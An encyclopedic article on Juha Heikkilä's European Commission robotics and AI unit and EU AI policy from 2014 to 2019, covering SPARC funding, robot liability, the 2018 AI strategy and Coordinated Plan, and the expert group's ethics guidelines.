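# Juha Heikkilä and EU policy on artificial intelligence before the AI Act

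## Heikkilä's post and the EU robotics programme up to 2017

Juha Heikkilä is an official of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. From 2014 he led its unit for robotics and artificial intelligence, and he later became its adviser for AI. The unit belonged to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission department for digital policy. A head of unit is a middle manager, below a director and a director-general, who runs a team but does not adopt policy. The post mattered more than its rank suggests because the unit worked on the EU's AI strategy and the Coordinated Plan on AI, both from 2018, and on part of the 2020 White Paper, the consultation document that came before the EU's AI Act.

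Heikkilä came to the job from linguistics. He took a PhD in the subject at Cambridge and worked at the University of Helsinki on computational and corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text. EU Agenda's *Juha Heikkilä*, a speaker biography from late 2016, states that he joined the Commission in 1998 and had spent "more than 11 years" in the same unit, which puts his arrival there at about 2005. He started as a project officer and became deputy head in 2008 and head in May 2014. By then he had worked for roughly nine years in the unit, whose main business was funding robotics research.

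### From a unit's draft to a Commission decision

The Commission divides its departments into directorates, and directorates into units. The commissioners make decisions together as "the College" and share responsibility for everything they adopt, under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 February 2010 amending its Rules of Procedure* (2010). The AI strategy and the Coordinated Plan were Communications, policy documents that set out plans but create no legal duties. A Communication still goes through the same kind of internal consultation and adoption as a proposed law, according to the European Commission's *Decision-making process in the Commission*.

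A middle-ranking official usually writes the first draft, and the head of unit, the director and the director-general then revise it in turn. The political scientists Hartlapp, Metz and Rauh (2010), in *The agenda set by the EU Commission*, used 127 interviews, mostly about legislation, to reconstruct the next steps. The responsible commissioner and the commissioner's cabinet, a small personal office, must agree to the draft before formal consultation starts. The lead department then enters the text in a shared database. The other departments have around four weeks to agree, agree with comments or object, and silence counts as consent. The Secretariat-General, which coordinates the departments on the president's behalf, has a say on anything politically important. If the departments still disagree at the end, the lead department must attach their differing views to its draft.

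The commissioners can then adopt the text in writing, and it passes unless one of them objects before a deadline. Sensitive texts go to a meeting. Cabinet staff negotiate first, the heads of cabinet meet on a Monday, and two days later the College takes up whatever they left open. A majority of commissioners is enough to adopt a text, but votes are rare. One official told Hartlapp and colleagues that the College under President Barroso had held no formal votes by November 2009.

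Policy therefore had to pass through several people besides Heikkilä before it was finished. The European Commission's *Connect organisation chart* (2012), drafted in the spring when the Commission announced the new department, lists Libor Král as head of the robotics unit, Khalil Rouhana as director and Robert Madelin as director-general. Roberto Viola has led DG CONNECT since 2015, according to Armangau's *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief* (2024). Rouhana's directorate changed its name from Components and Systems to Digital Industry, and in late 2016 the Commission promoted him to deputy director-general but had not yet set a start date, according to Parlementaire Monitor's *European Commission appoints new Deputy Directors-General to three of its departments* (2016). Lucilla Sioli later became director for "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry", responsible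 for developing AI policy, according to the European Forum Alpbach. At the political level, Vice-President Neelie Kroes signed the 2013 robotics contract, and Andrus Ansip was later vice-president for the digital single market.

A single official can sometimes shape a law a good deal, even though the text passes through many hands. Neil Kinnock, a former transport commissioner, told British peers that the law making airlines compensate passengers "bumped" off overbooked flights began with an official who had seen it happen (House of Lords, *Initiation of EU Legislation*). In *Conflict inside the European Commission is a key factor in shaping EU legislation*, Hartlapp, Metz and Rauh (2015) likewise found that officials, not commissioners, often make far-reaching choices. The lead department has a particular advantage because it writes the first draft, which settles how everyone else will see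 the problem.

But the same research makes it risky to name an author. The 2015 study followed 48 pieces of legislation from 1999 to 2009. Departments disagreed substantially over more than three quarters of them, typically with three or four departments involved, and forming a position took 25.6 months on average. A Communication is not a law and may well move faster, with fewer disputes. Public records are poor for both. College discussions are confidential, and after 2000 the Secretariat-General stopped publishing which departments had contributed to a proposal. An outsider can usually find out which department led on a document, but hardly ever who wrote a given paragraph. The story of the bumped passengers is public only because a commissioner told it.

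Similarly, the statement that Heikkilä's unit was "instrumental" in developing the 2018 strategy comes from an OECD biography, *Juha Heikkilä*, and speakers and experts commonly supply such texts themselves. The statement also describes the unit's role, not his own.

### Paying for robots

The one kind of decision a head of unit could take concerned funding. European Commission rules allow a director-general, with the commissioner's agreement, to delegate to a head of unit certain decisions on selecting projects and awarding grants. Funding was the unit's main work for most of its existence. The Commission had funded a programme on cognitive systems (artificial systems that perceive, reason and learn) and robotics since 2004, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Juha Heikkilä*. By 2018, biographies such as Aarhus University's *Juha Heikkilä* put the annual budget at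 €70–80 million.

Heikkilä's deputy, Cécile Huet, presented the programme's funding figures to French applicants in Paris in July 2016. In *Robotics in the EU programme*, Huet (2016) reported more than €550 million in funding for robotics in 2007–2013 and more than 100 projects then running, with over 700 partners. The projects included robots for crop picking in greenhouses, nuclear waste handling, eye surgery, asbestos removal and floor scrubbing. German organisations received 27.6% of the money in the first two calls of Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014–2020, followed by Italian ones with 15.5% and British ones with 13.1%.

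Huet acknowledged that too few research results became products and that industry did not know enough about what the laboratories could offer. The Commission's remedy was SPARC, its robotics partnership with European industry and researchers, set up in 2014.

SPARC was a "contractual" public-private partnership, one of ten that shared €7.15 billion of Horizon 2020 money. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the main feature of these partnerships was that the Commission consulted industry before it fixed the topics of its funding calls. The Commission needed a body it could sign a contract with, so 35 organisations founded the association euRobotics in Brussels in September 2012. Kroes and the association's president, Bernd Liepert, signed the contract on 17 December 2013, and the public launch followed at a Munich trade fair on 3 June 2014, a few weeks after Heikkilä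 took over the unit.

euRobotics' *About SPARC* describes the yearly cycle. Members of the association worked in 25 "topic groups", some for a sector such as farming or medicine, others for a technology or for suppliers. Under a broader research agenda, the groups contributed to a technical roadmap that the association revised every year. The roadmap was the basis for recommendations on what the Commission should fund and through which type of project. The association and the Commission met regularly in a Partnership Board to settle the joint strategy. The Commission alone then wrote the calls for proposals, ran them and signed the grants.

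Huet stressed this last point to the applicants. Independent experts helped the Commission judge proposals, the private side had no part in the selection, and members of euRobotics got no preference. Membership did bring "an opportunity to be involved in shaping future funding directions". The selection rules protected against favouritism in individual grants, but they offered less protection against the programme drifting towards what the association's organised members wanted, since companies and institutes that hoped to win the money also helped decide what it was for. The association's answer to this concern was that anyone could join.

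The calls that closed in April 2017 offered €85 million, of which €43 million was for research projects, €30 million for projects closer to the market, €7 million for cities to buy robots still under development and €5 million for coordination and support.

### The promises made in 2014

The Commission committed up to €700 million to SPARC over seven years. That averages up to €100 million a year, more than the €70–80 million usually given as the unit's budget, and the biographies that give both figures do not explain the gap. The private pledge of €2.1 billion was less definite. The Commission's launch text, which the news site Robohub carried as *EU launches world's largest civilian robotics programme* (2014), said that euRobotics "will invest" the sum. euRobotics' own release, *€2.8 billion to strengthen EU lead in robotics* (2014), described it as the overall investment of European industry.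 The second version is more believable, since a non-profit association of 180 companies and research organisations is unlikely to have had €2.1 billion to spend. On that reading, the €2.8 billion in the headline was not a single fund open to applications.

The launch text predicted over 240,000 new jobs in Europe and a rise in Europe's share of the world robotics market to 42%, worth an extra €4 billion a year. euRobotics put the share at the time at 32% overall, with 63% for non-military professional service robots, about a third for industrial robots and 14% for domestic robots. It credited SPARC with a 14% increase in market share and about €44 billion in additional turnover over 2014–2020.

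These figures do not fit together well. The rise from 32% to 42% is ten points, so the 14% presumably compares Europe with SPARC to Europe without it. €4 billion a year for seven years is €28 billion, not €44 billion. Both sets of figures came from the two parties to the contract when they were presenting it to the public, and are better read as ambitions than as predictions.

No one seems to have published a comparison of the jobs or market-share forecasts with what happened. A 2017 mid-term review of nine of the contractual partnerships judged that "overall the management of the cPPPs has been efficient", according to EFFRA (2017), the association behind a sister partnership on factories. That judgment does not show whether the forecast 240,000 jobs were created. A proper test would have to estimate how European robotics would have fared without SPARC, which would be hard for a programme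 of this size in a market that was growing anyway.

### How AI entered the unit's name

In 2012 the unit was called "Robotics". Its mission statement, in the European Commission's *Who we are and what we do*, covered robotics and cognitive systems, the planned partnership with industry, and the "many ethical & legal issues" hindering wider use of robots, but did not mention artificial intelligence.

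The unit's new name appears on Huet's slides of 7 July 2016, which she signs as deputy head of "Unit A1 Robotics and AI". Smart Systems Integration's *Reorganisation of DG CNCT as from 1 July 2016* dates DG CONNECT's reorganisation to six days earlier. The renaming was very probably part of it, though no announcement confirms this. Heikkilä's EU Agenda biography for a November 2016 summit on AI and ethics still gave his title as "Head of Unit, Robotics", but its text referred to "the unit now called Robotics and Artificial Intelligence".

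The description of the unit's earlier work changed along with the name. According to the 2016 biography, the unit had been funding "Cognitive Systems and Robotics" for about 12 years. In the Aarhus University version, the same programme was called "Cognitive Systems, Robotics and AI". The added term fits, because research on machines that perceive and learn is AI research by most definitions, but nobody had felt the need to use it before.

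The unit's remit changed more than its name did. The International Institute of Communications biography adds that the unit is "also in charge of developing and coordinating" the Commission's AI activities, and Knowledge4Innovation's *Juha Heikkilä* makes the stronger claim that it "develops the Commission policy" on AI. Neither text is dated, so it is hard to tell exactly when the funding team became a policy team, but it happened between the summer of 2016 and the strategy of April 2018.

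It may have mattered that AI policy started in a team like this. Hartlapp and colleagues expected Commission departments that mostly distribute money to see problems differently from those that mostly write rules, and to listen to different outside interests. They were writing about whole departments, and this was more an expectation than a finding, but it fits the robotics unit. Heikkilä's team knew how to draw up a roadmap with industry, run a call for proposals and build a partnership, and its regular contacts were roboticists and companies. Law and ethics were in its mission statement from 2012, but the team treated them as something to sort out so that people would use more robots. In the 2017 calls, the €5 million for coordination and support covered standards and regulation as well as community outreach and robot competitions.

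## The case Heikkilä made for AI and the Commission's two plans of 2018

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose laws on robotics and AI. Members of the Parliament (MEPs) cannot introduce EU legislation, and the treaty only lets them request a proposal, which the Commission can decline if it gives reasons. The MEPs wanted a register of advanced robots, possibly a European agency for robotics and AI, a "black box" to record what advanced robots did and why, and a code of conduct for the engineers who build them. They also wanted Europe to set the standards first, so that it would not have to follow other countries' rules, as EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) explained.

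Most of the press coverage was about the Parliament's request that the Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", one of several options for compensating people whom robots injure.

### Who pays when a robot does harm

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) starts from a gap in the law. A victim could already claim from a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a victim could also claim from the producer without proving negligence, but had to prove the damage, a defect and the link between the two. A care robot might leave the factory in good order, learn for months in a patient's home, and then injure the patient by doing something that nobody had taught it or could have predicted. No one would have been careless, and the robot may have had no defect when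 the producer sold it. The Parliament feared that as robots learned more for themselves, more victims would have nobody to claim from. It acknowledged that the law could sometimes hold makers, owners or users liable without fault (strictly liable), so the gap was narrower than the example suggests.

The Parliament left the Commission to choose between two principles of liability. Under strict liability, the victim would need to prove only the damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, liability would fall on whoever was able to reduce the risk. Compensation would need funding under either principle, and most of the options dealt with how to provide it: compulsory insurance, as for cars; a fund for cases that insurance did not cover; limited liability for companies that paid into the fund; and a registration number that would let a victim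 identify the fund behind a particular robot.

The last item on the list was electronic personality, a way of making a robot itself responsible for the damage it caused. The Parliament wanted the Commission to study it "in the long run". In the same resolution, the Parliament stated that, for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

Kalogeraki's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) reports that Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg MEP who steered the resolution, told the plenary the day before the vote that there was no question of treating robots as humans. Her statement did little to change the coverage. A commentator in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) thought it "a great shame" that most reports had led with personhood, which the commentator considered less important than the proposed code of conduct.

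There were better reasons than the headlines to object to electronic personhood. A robot owns nothing, so it could compensate a victim only from insurance or money that people had set aside for it, and neither requires a new kind of legal person. Personhood might even do harm, because a manufacturer that could pay a fixed sum into a fund and leave the robot liable for the rest would have less reason to make the robot safe.

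The natural defence of legal personhood for robots is that a company is a legal person too, and nobody mistakes a company for a human being. A paper in *Envisioning Robots in Society* (2018), the proceedings of a Vienna conference, addressed this kind of argument. Its author doubted that lawyers or the public could keep a legal fiction about robots separate from beliefs about what robots really are, and urged "great caution". Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, argued at the same conference that identifying too closely with machines usually makes it harder to form coherent policy on them.

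The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies took the same position in 2019, finding no need to give autonomous systems legal personality because the law could attribute the harm they caused to existing people or organisations.

### What Heikkilä said, and what Viola wrote

Heikkilä spoke at several of these discussions. In April 2017 he spoke at a dinner debate that Delvaux hosted in the Parliament. Knowledge4Innovation's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) also lists as speakers Salla Saastamoinen, the Commission's director for civil and commercial justice, and Vincent Müller, who chaired the euRobotics topic group on ethical, legal and socio-economic issues. A second dinner that November covered the benefits and risks of robotics, including the danger of a few companies holding most of the power (Knowledge4Innovation, 2017). The organisers' listings do not record what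 Heikkilä said.

His keynote at the Vienna conference comes closer to a statement of his own. He gave the half-hour talk on 16 February 2018, a year to the day after the Parliament's vote. His abstract, in the University of Vienna's *Envisioning Robots in Society* (2018), lists as topics the "overall rationale for EU action", the background to research funding, Europe's position internationally and the Commission's "current thinking". It makes no claim about growth, jobs, law or ethics that anyone could check. The published version, Heikkilä (2018), in *The EU Perspective on Robotics and AI*, takes up one page of the proceedings.

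Two other texts from this period are easy to connect with Heikkilä because they cover his unit's subject. One is a speech giving the Commission's "first reaction" to the Parliament's report. Its introduction, reposted as the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), is in the first person but has no byline, so there is no basis for crediting the speech to him. The other is *Robotics will be a key driver of economic growth* (Viola, 2017), an article published in the Parliament Magazine on 11 December 2017 under the byline of Roberto Viola, his director-general. Heikkilä's unit may well have supplied material for it, but nothing public shows that. The article sets out the position of Heikkilä's department, DG CONNECT, and is the fullest version of its case from the months before the AI strategy.

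Viola expected AI and robotics to drive economic and productivity growth, but gave no figure. Two months later he said the "viability" of businesses, presumably meaning their profitability, could rise by 38% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2018). Such forecasts depend on companies adopting the technology, and few had made much progress. Commission figures show that only 25% of large EU companies and 10% of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics in 2017.

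The article's introduction called Europe a world leader in AI and robotics, a claim the figures only partly supported. Europe made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots, and 32 of the 100 most-cited AI research institutions were European, against 30 American and 15 Chinese. But Europe trailed in private investment, which in 2016 came to roughly €2.4–3.2 billion, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, about five times the European figure. The Commission itself published these numbers four months after Viola's article.

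Viola offered a vision of future work more than a forecast, in which robots would carry the bed linen so that nurses could look after patients, and would inspect oil tanks and sort nuclear waste. Viola opposed a tax on robots "for the time being" because it could discourage investment, and wanted to retrain workers instead, but conceded that the evidence on jobs was "less conclusive than it appears". Vice-President Ansip had also said in Science|Business' *Robots are coming, but not for your job, says EU digital chief* (2017) that he did not believe in mass unemployment, but did not think anybody really knew.

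That was a fair reading of the evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the confidence about growth. Much of the expected productivity gain would come from doing the same work with fewer hours of labour, so anyone unsure how much work would be automated should be about as unsure of the economic benefit.

Viola's legal argument was weaker. He thought it "probably too far-fetched and speculative" to see a need to regulate human-like AI of the Hollywood kind, but the Parliament's liability problem arose with any machine, human-like or not, that learned from experience and then did something its maker had not foreseen. Viola welcomed the Parliament's recommendations and noted that the Commission was evaluating its existing directives on defective products and machinery. Some MEPs were also cautious about new law. Michał Boni, who later co-hosted the November dinner, had told the plenary that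 this was "not the time for strong regulation" (European Parliament, 2017).

On ethics, Viola argued that Europe could guarantee dignity and privacy only if it kept investing and stayed in the lead. The argument has some merit, since whoever builds a technology makes many of the choices about it. But the EU could also protect its values by regulating access to its market. Its new General Data Protection Regulation was about to apply to foreign companies serving people in Europe, whether or not Europe led in AI.

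### The AI strategy of April 2018

The heads of government had asked for "a European approach to artificial intelligence" in October 2017, and the Commission adopted its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) defines AI as systems that show "intelligent behaviour" by taking in their surroundings and acting on them, partly on their own, in pursuit of a particular goal. The definition is a little circular, because it leaves "intelligent" unexplained. Its main effect was to make AI policy cover far more than the robots that Heikkilä's unit had funded for most of its existence. The Parliament had wanted a definition of "smart robots" that required at least some physical body. The Commission's definition also included pure software such as voice assistants, search engines and face recognition, with spam filters as an everyday example.

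The first of the strategy's three aims was to strengthen Europe's technological and industrial capacity and get more organisations to use AI. The Commission planned an "AI-on-demand platform", a single place where users could find data, computing power, tools and algorithms. The platform would work with more than 400 Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres that advise companies on technology. The strategy gives the example of a small maker of car parts that asks its hub how AI could improve production. Experts visit the factory, study the process, propose a change and help carry it out, and the EU pays part of the cost. The Commission also wanted places to test AI in healthcare, transport, infrastructure inspection, farming and manufacturing. On the same day as the strategy, it published measures to open up more public data.

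The second aim was to prepare for social and economic change. The Commission had less power here, because education and labour policy belong mainly to the member states. It offered retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation, traineeships in digital skills and more analysis of the labour market. It also intended to widen an EU fund for workers who lose their jobs when production moves abroad, so that it also covered jobs lost to automation.

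The third aim was an "appropriate ethical and legal framework". The Commission promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and gave the task to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission also promised to issue, by mid-2019, guidance on applying the product liability directive to new technology and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules. The strategy acknowledged that AI products "may act in ways that were not envisaged" when they first went into operation, a point Viola's article had left out. The strategy did not take up the idea of electronic persons.

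The strategy also contained no proposal for an AI law, although the Parliament had asked for one. After it came out, Viola confirmed to MEPs that DG CONNECT planned no AI legislation before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported that industry groups and trade unions received the strategy fairly well.

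### Where the €20 billion was to come from

The strategy's best-known figure is €20 billion, which appears first as a total for 2018–2020 and then as an annual amount for the following decade.

| | Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private AI research and development in the EU (estimate) | 2017 | €4–5 billion | €4–5 billion |
| Target for public and private investment | 2018–2020 | at least €20 billion | about €6.7 billion |
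| Commission funding through Horizon 2020 | 2018–2020 | €1.5 billion | €0.5 billion |
| Further investment expected through existing partnerships | 2018–2020 | €2.5 billion | about €0.8 billion |
| Later target for public and private investment | after 2020 | more than €20 billion a year | more than €20 billion |

If investment had stayed at its 2017 level, it would have totalled €12–15 billion over the three years, so the first target required an extra €5–8 billion. The second target required about three times as much investment per year as the first.

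The Commission's €1.5 billion and the €2.5 billion it expected through partnerships such as SPARC came to €4 billion, only a fifth of the €20 billion total. The other €16 billion had to come from national governments and companies, which had not committed to it. The Commission said investment would reach about €7 billion a year "if" member states and the private sector made similar efforts. Even then, total public and private investment would have been well below what North American companies alone had invested in 2016.

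The Commission described its own contribution, €1.5 billion for 2018–2020 compared with €1.1 billion for 2014–2017, as an increase of about 70%. That figure compares annual averages, since the totals differ by only 36%. The rounded totals give a rise of about 80% in the annual average, so the 70% is presumably based on more exact numbers.

The 2017 starting point is less reliable, because nobody had counted what Europe spent on AI. The Commission knew that about 13% of its own research budget for information and communication technology had gone to AI since 2014, and it assumed a similar share for governments and companies. Most of the €4–5 billion was business spending, so the accuracy of the baseline depended mainly on whether companies devoted a similar share of their research budgets to AI. If their true share was 20%, the business figure should have been about 50% higher.

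### The unit's part in the strategy and the plan

The OECD biography credits Heikkilä's unit with a part in both the AI strategy and the Coordinated Plan that followed in December. His deputy, Huet, also publicly presented the strategy's funding, social, ethical and legal parts in the slide deck *Artificial Intelligence*. This supports the biography's account, although officials often present policies that colleagues wrote.

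Some parts of the strategy look much more like the unit's usual work than others. The unit had worked on research funding, testing sites and partnerships with industry for years, and the strategy names robotics as a European strength to reinforce. The liability review needed a different kind of expertise. This comparison is a guess based on the content and does not show who drafted which section.

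### The Coordinated Plan of December 2018

Since most of the money had to come from elsewhere, the Commission needed the member states. On 10 April 2018, two weeks before the strategy, 24 of them and Norway had signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. The other four, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania, had signed by December. The Commission described the process as voluntary.

National officials and the Commission then worked on a joint plan from June to November, in an existing group on digitising industry. Norway and Switzerland also took part. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was the first edition of a "rolling" plan, which they meant to review every year and perhaps continue until 2027.

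The plan set out joint action on investment, data, talent and trust. On investment, the Commission wanted the separate partnerships for robotics and big data to agree on a common research agenda, as a step towards a single partnership on AI. It also hoped to mobilise an initial €100 million in 2020 for young companies working on AI and blockchain. For data, the plan proposed shared "data spaces" and large sites for testing AI. It also proposed adapting education and training to develop talent. To build trust, it proposed putting the coming ethics guidelines into practice and reviewing existing law "where needed".

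National strategies were meant to turn this into spending. France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom already had one, and thirteen countries were preparing theirs. The plan is inconsistent about how firm the commitment was. In one passage, all member states "need to" put a strategy in place, but a few lines later they "are encouraged to" do so by mid-2019, with the form and contents left to each of them. The second wording was closer to the legal position, because the plan was a Communication and governments broke no rule if they missed the date or spent nothing.

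The later investment target also became weaker. In the April strategy, the EU was to aim for more than €20 billion a year "over the following decade", or more than €200 billion in total. In the December plan, investment would rise "progressively" to €20 billion a year in the course of the decade. On that reading, Europe could meet the target by reaching €20 billion only at the end of the decade, and would then invest far less in total.

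The Commission and the member states set the target of €20 billion by 2020 before agreeing what to count as AI investment. Under the plan, they were to identify "relevant investment parameters" during 2019. Whether Europe reached the target therefore depends a good deal on the definition used.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the results in a special report in May 2024. It found that the Commission had increased its own spending on AI research but had not brought in much more private co-funding. Coordination with the member states had little effect because the Commission lacked the necessary governance tools and information. The auditors also criticised the investment targets, unchanged since 2018, as vague and out of date. Over the three years of the first target, the gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States had more than doubled, to over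 €10 billion a year.

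## The High-Level Expert Group and its Ethics Guidelines

The Commission's call for members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) ran from 9 March to 9 April 2018, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Commission did not adopt an AI strategy until about two weeks after the call closed.

Many governments and private organisations had already published ethical principles for AI. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by Nathalie Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group at DG CONNECT, gives the fullest account of why the Commission wanted another set. A company selling AI across the EU could not tell which principles to follow, and most of the principles were too abstract to help an engineer. The Commission already had a group of academic ethics advisers, whose March 2018 statement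 on AI became the experts' starting point. But turning a principle such as transparency into practical steps also required engineers, lawyers and the companies that would have to carry them out. Using outsiders probably also suited the Commission because an expert group's advice does not bind it.

The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) announced the group's 52 members on 14 June. They came from universities, business and civil society. According to Smuha, 28 countries were represented and 44% of the members were women. Members included people from Google, the insurer AXA, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics and the European Trade Union Confederation, as well as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

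The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU and its member states. Some members criticised the nine-month deadline for the guidelines.

### Who wrote and who organised

The members wrote the texts and Commission staff organised the work. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, DG CONNECT convened the meetings, provided the secretariat and appointed the chairs of the two working groups. It could also replace a member who missed two meetings in a row. According to slides that the European Commission published from a Helsinki meeting in October 2018, members were to draft in subgroups and send their sections to Smuha for a master version on which everyone could comment. Staff had some room to influence the wording when they combined the sections,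 but the deliberations were confidential, so it is hard to tell whether they did.

The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) record that Sioli, the director, asked for guidelines that people could put into practice in every field. When members asked who the audience was, the Commission added that the framework "must not be overambitious or theoretical".

Heikkilä's OECD biography describes his unit only as "engaging with" the group, which probably understates its role. The unit's name is on the letterhead of the group's first agenda, the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018). The European Commission (2018) also named the unit as the "team responsible" on the page listing the members, and the register of expert groups gave the unit's mailbox as a contact address. The unit very likely ran at least part of the secretariat.

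The minutes of the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, list Heikkilä and his deputy, Huet, among the Commission staff but record no remark by either. Rouhana, the deputy director-general, chaired the meeting until he handed over to Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the member appointed to lead the group. In January 2019 an official from Heikkilä's unit told churches and humanist organisations that the draft guidelines were the work of independent experts and not of the Commission. The official's name is blacked out in the public version of the report, the European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), so the speaker may have been Heikkilä or a colleague.

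A 2018 speaker biography lists Heikkilä for a conference session on AI and "ethical issues of data management" but does not include what he said. There seems to be no public record from these years of him commenting on the expert group or on voluntary ethics guidance.

### From the draft to the final text

The AI HLEG published the first version of its guidelines, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. In the draft, Trustworthy AI had two components: an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and technical robustness. The group took its five ethical principles from an earlier project, AI4People. Four came from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. The fifth, "explicability", means roughly that people can find out how a system works and who is answerable for it.

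The draft drew comments from 511 organisations and individuals in six weeks. Many objected that it mixed up ethics and law. If legal duties appear in a voluntary document alongside ethical ideals, a company may treat both as optional, or offer its ethics as a substitute for regulation. A small "legal task force" of members went through the text to remove this risk. Other respondents found the aim of Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" too narrow, because systems built elsewhere also affect people in Europe. Some asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the members added a section on trade-offs.

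The final Guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI now had to be lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness covered a system's social setting as well as its engineering. The members dropped the principle of doing good, which had divided them. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) lists the remaining four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

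The members reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, mainly by merging those that overlapped. The summaries below follow the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the matches with the draft's requirements are approximate.

| Final requirement | Closest items in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy | Informed decisions by people, who can oversee the system |
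| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Accuracy, reliability, security and a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; data governance | Protection of personal data, and data of good quality |
| Transparency | Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, and notice that a system is AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | Avoiding unfair bias, and access for people with disabilities |
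| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Effects on society, future generations and other living beings |
| Accountability | Accountability | Audits, responsibility for outcomes and redress |

### The assessment list applied to hiring software

The last chapter of the Guidelines is an assessment list that turns the seven requirements into questions for developers and users of AI. One such developer might be a company that makes software for ranking job applicants and trains it on a client's past hiring decisions.

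If the client mostly hired men, the software may learn to rank women lower, even without data on applicants' sex, because details such as career breaks can indicate it. The fairness requirement means looking for such biases before training. One question on the list is whether the developer has a working definition of fairness and a way to measure it. The developer could try to shortlist men and women at the same rate, or to give equally qualified men and women the same chance. If the men and women who apply differ in their qualifications, the software usually cannot do both, and the list leaves the choice to the developer.

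Privacy can then conflict with fairness. To test the rankings for ethnic bias, the developer needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but the privacy requirement gives it reason not to collect such sensitive data. The members knew of this conflict, and their draft advised developers to document such trade-offs.

Human oversight means that a recruiter can depart from the software's ranking. This is easy to allow formally, but a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 applications will never discover a good candidate ranked 350th. A developer who took the requirement seriously might have the recruiter also read a random sample of the lower-ranked applications.

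For transparency, the developer would keep records of the data and the rankings, tell applicants that they are dealing with AI and explain the results in terms they can follow. For accountability, the developer would give rejected applicants a way to seek redress and arrange outside audits, which are especially important for systems that affect fundamental rights, such as hiring software.

The Guidelines set no penalty for a developer who answered "no" to every question, but some of the duties they described were already law. The General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

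### The dispute over red lines

In the autumn of 2018 a subgroup of members was working on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the agenda for 8 November, lists "Thomas & Urs" as the subgroup's leaders, meaning Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann. The draft published six weeks later instead had a section on "critical concerns", which covered identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, mass scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons. The members added that they had not agreed how far these areas raised concerns.

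On 19 March 2019, shortly before the Guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines and that the Guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". In an April op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the text a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. At a conference reported on by Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that by "ethics washing" he meant companies cultivating ethical debates to delay regulation.

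Ursula Pachl, the member from the consumer organisation BEUC, says in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* that industry members wanted to play down the risks. She names Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, as the person who made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt, shared Metzinger's disappointment (Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

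Smuha, writing in her own name, replies that the group adopted the Guidelines by consensus, so no single interest could impose its views. Any member could also have refused to sign and written a dissent, and none did. But a consensus rule also makes it easier for a determined minority to keep a sentence out of the text, and a red line is the kind of sentence a minority would want to keep out. Metzinger's signature is consistent with his criticism, since he thought that a weak text was still better than anything the United States or China had. Smuha adds that opinions often did not divide by sector on the most controversial points, such as whether to include very advanced AI among the concerns, but this does not contradict Pachl's account of the red lines.

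Smuha has a better answer to the charge of ethics washing. She argues that critics should blame the Commission, not the experts, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the same experts were about to advise on new ones. She also points out that nobody had declared a moratorium on regulation. However, DG CONNECT had no plans for an AI law at the time, as Viola had told MEPs.

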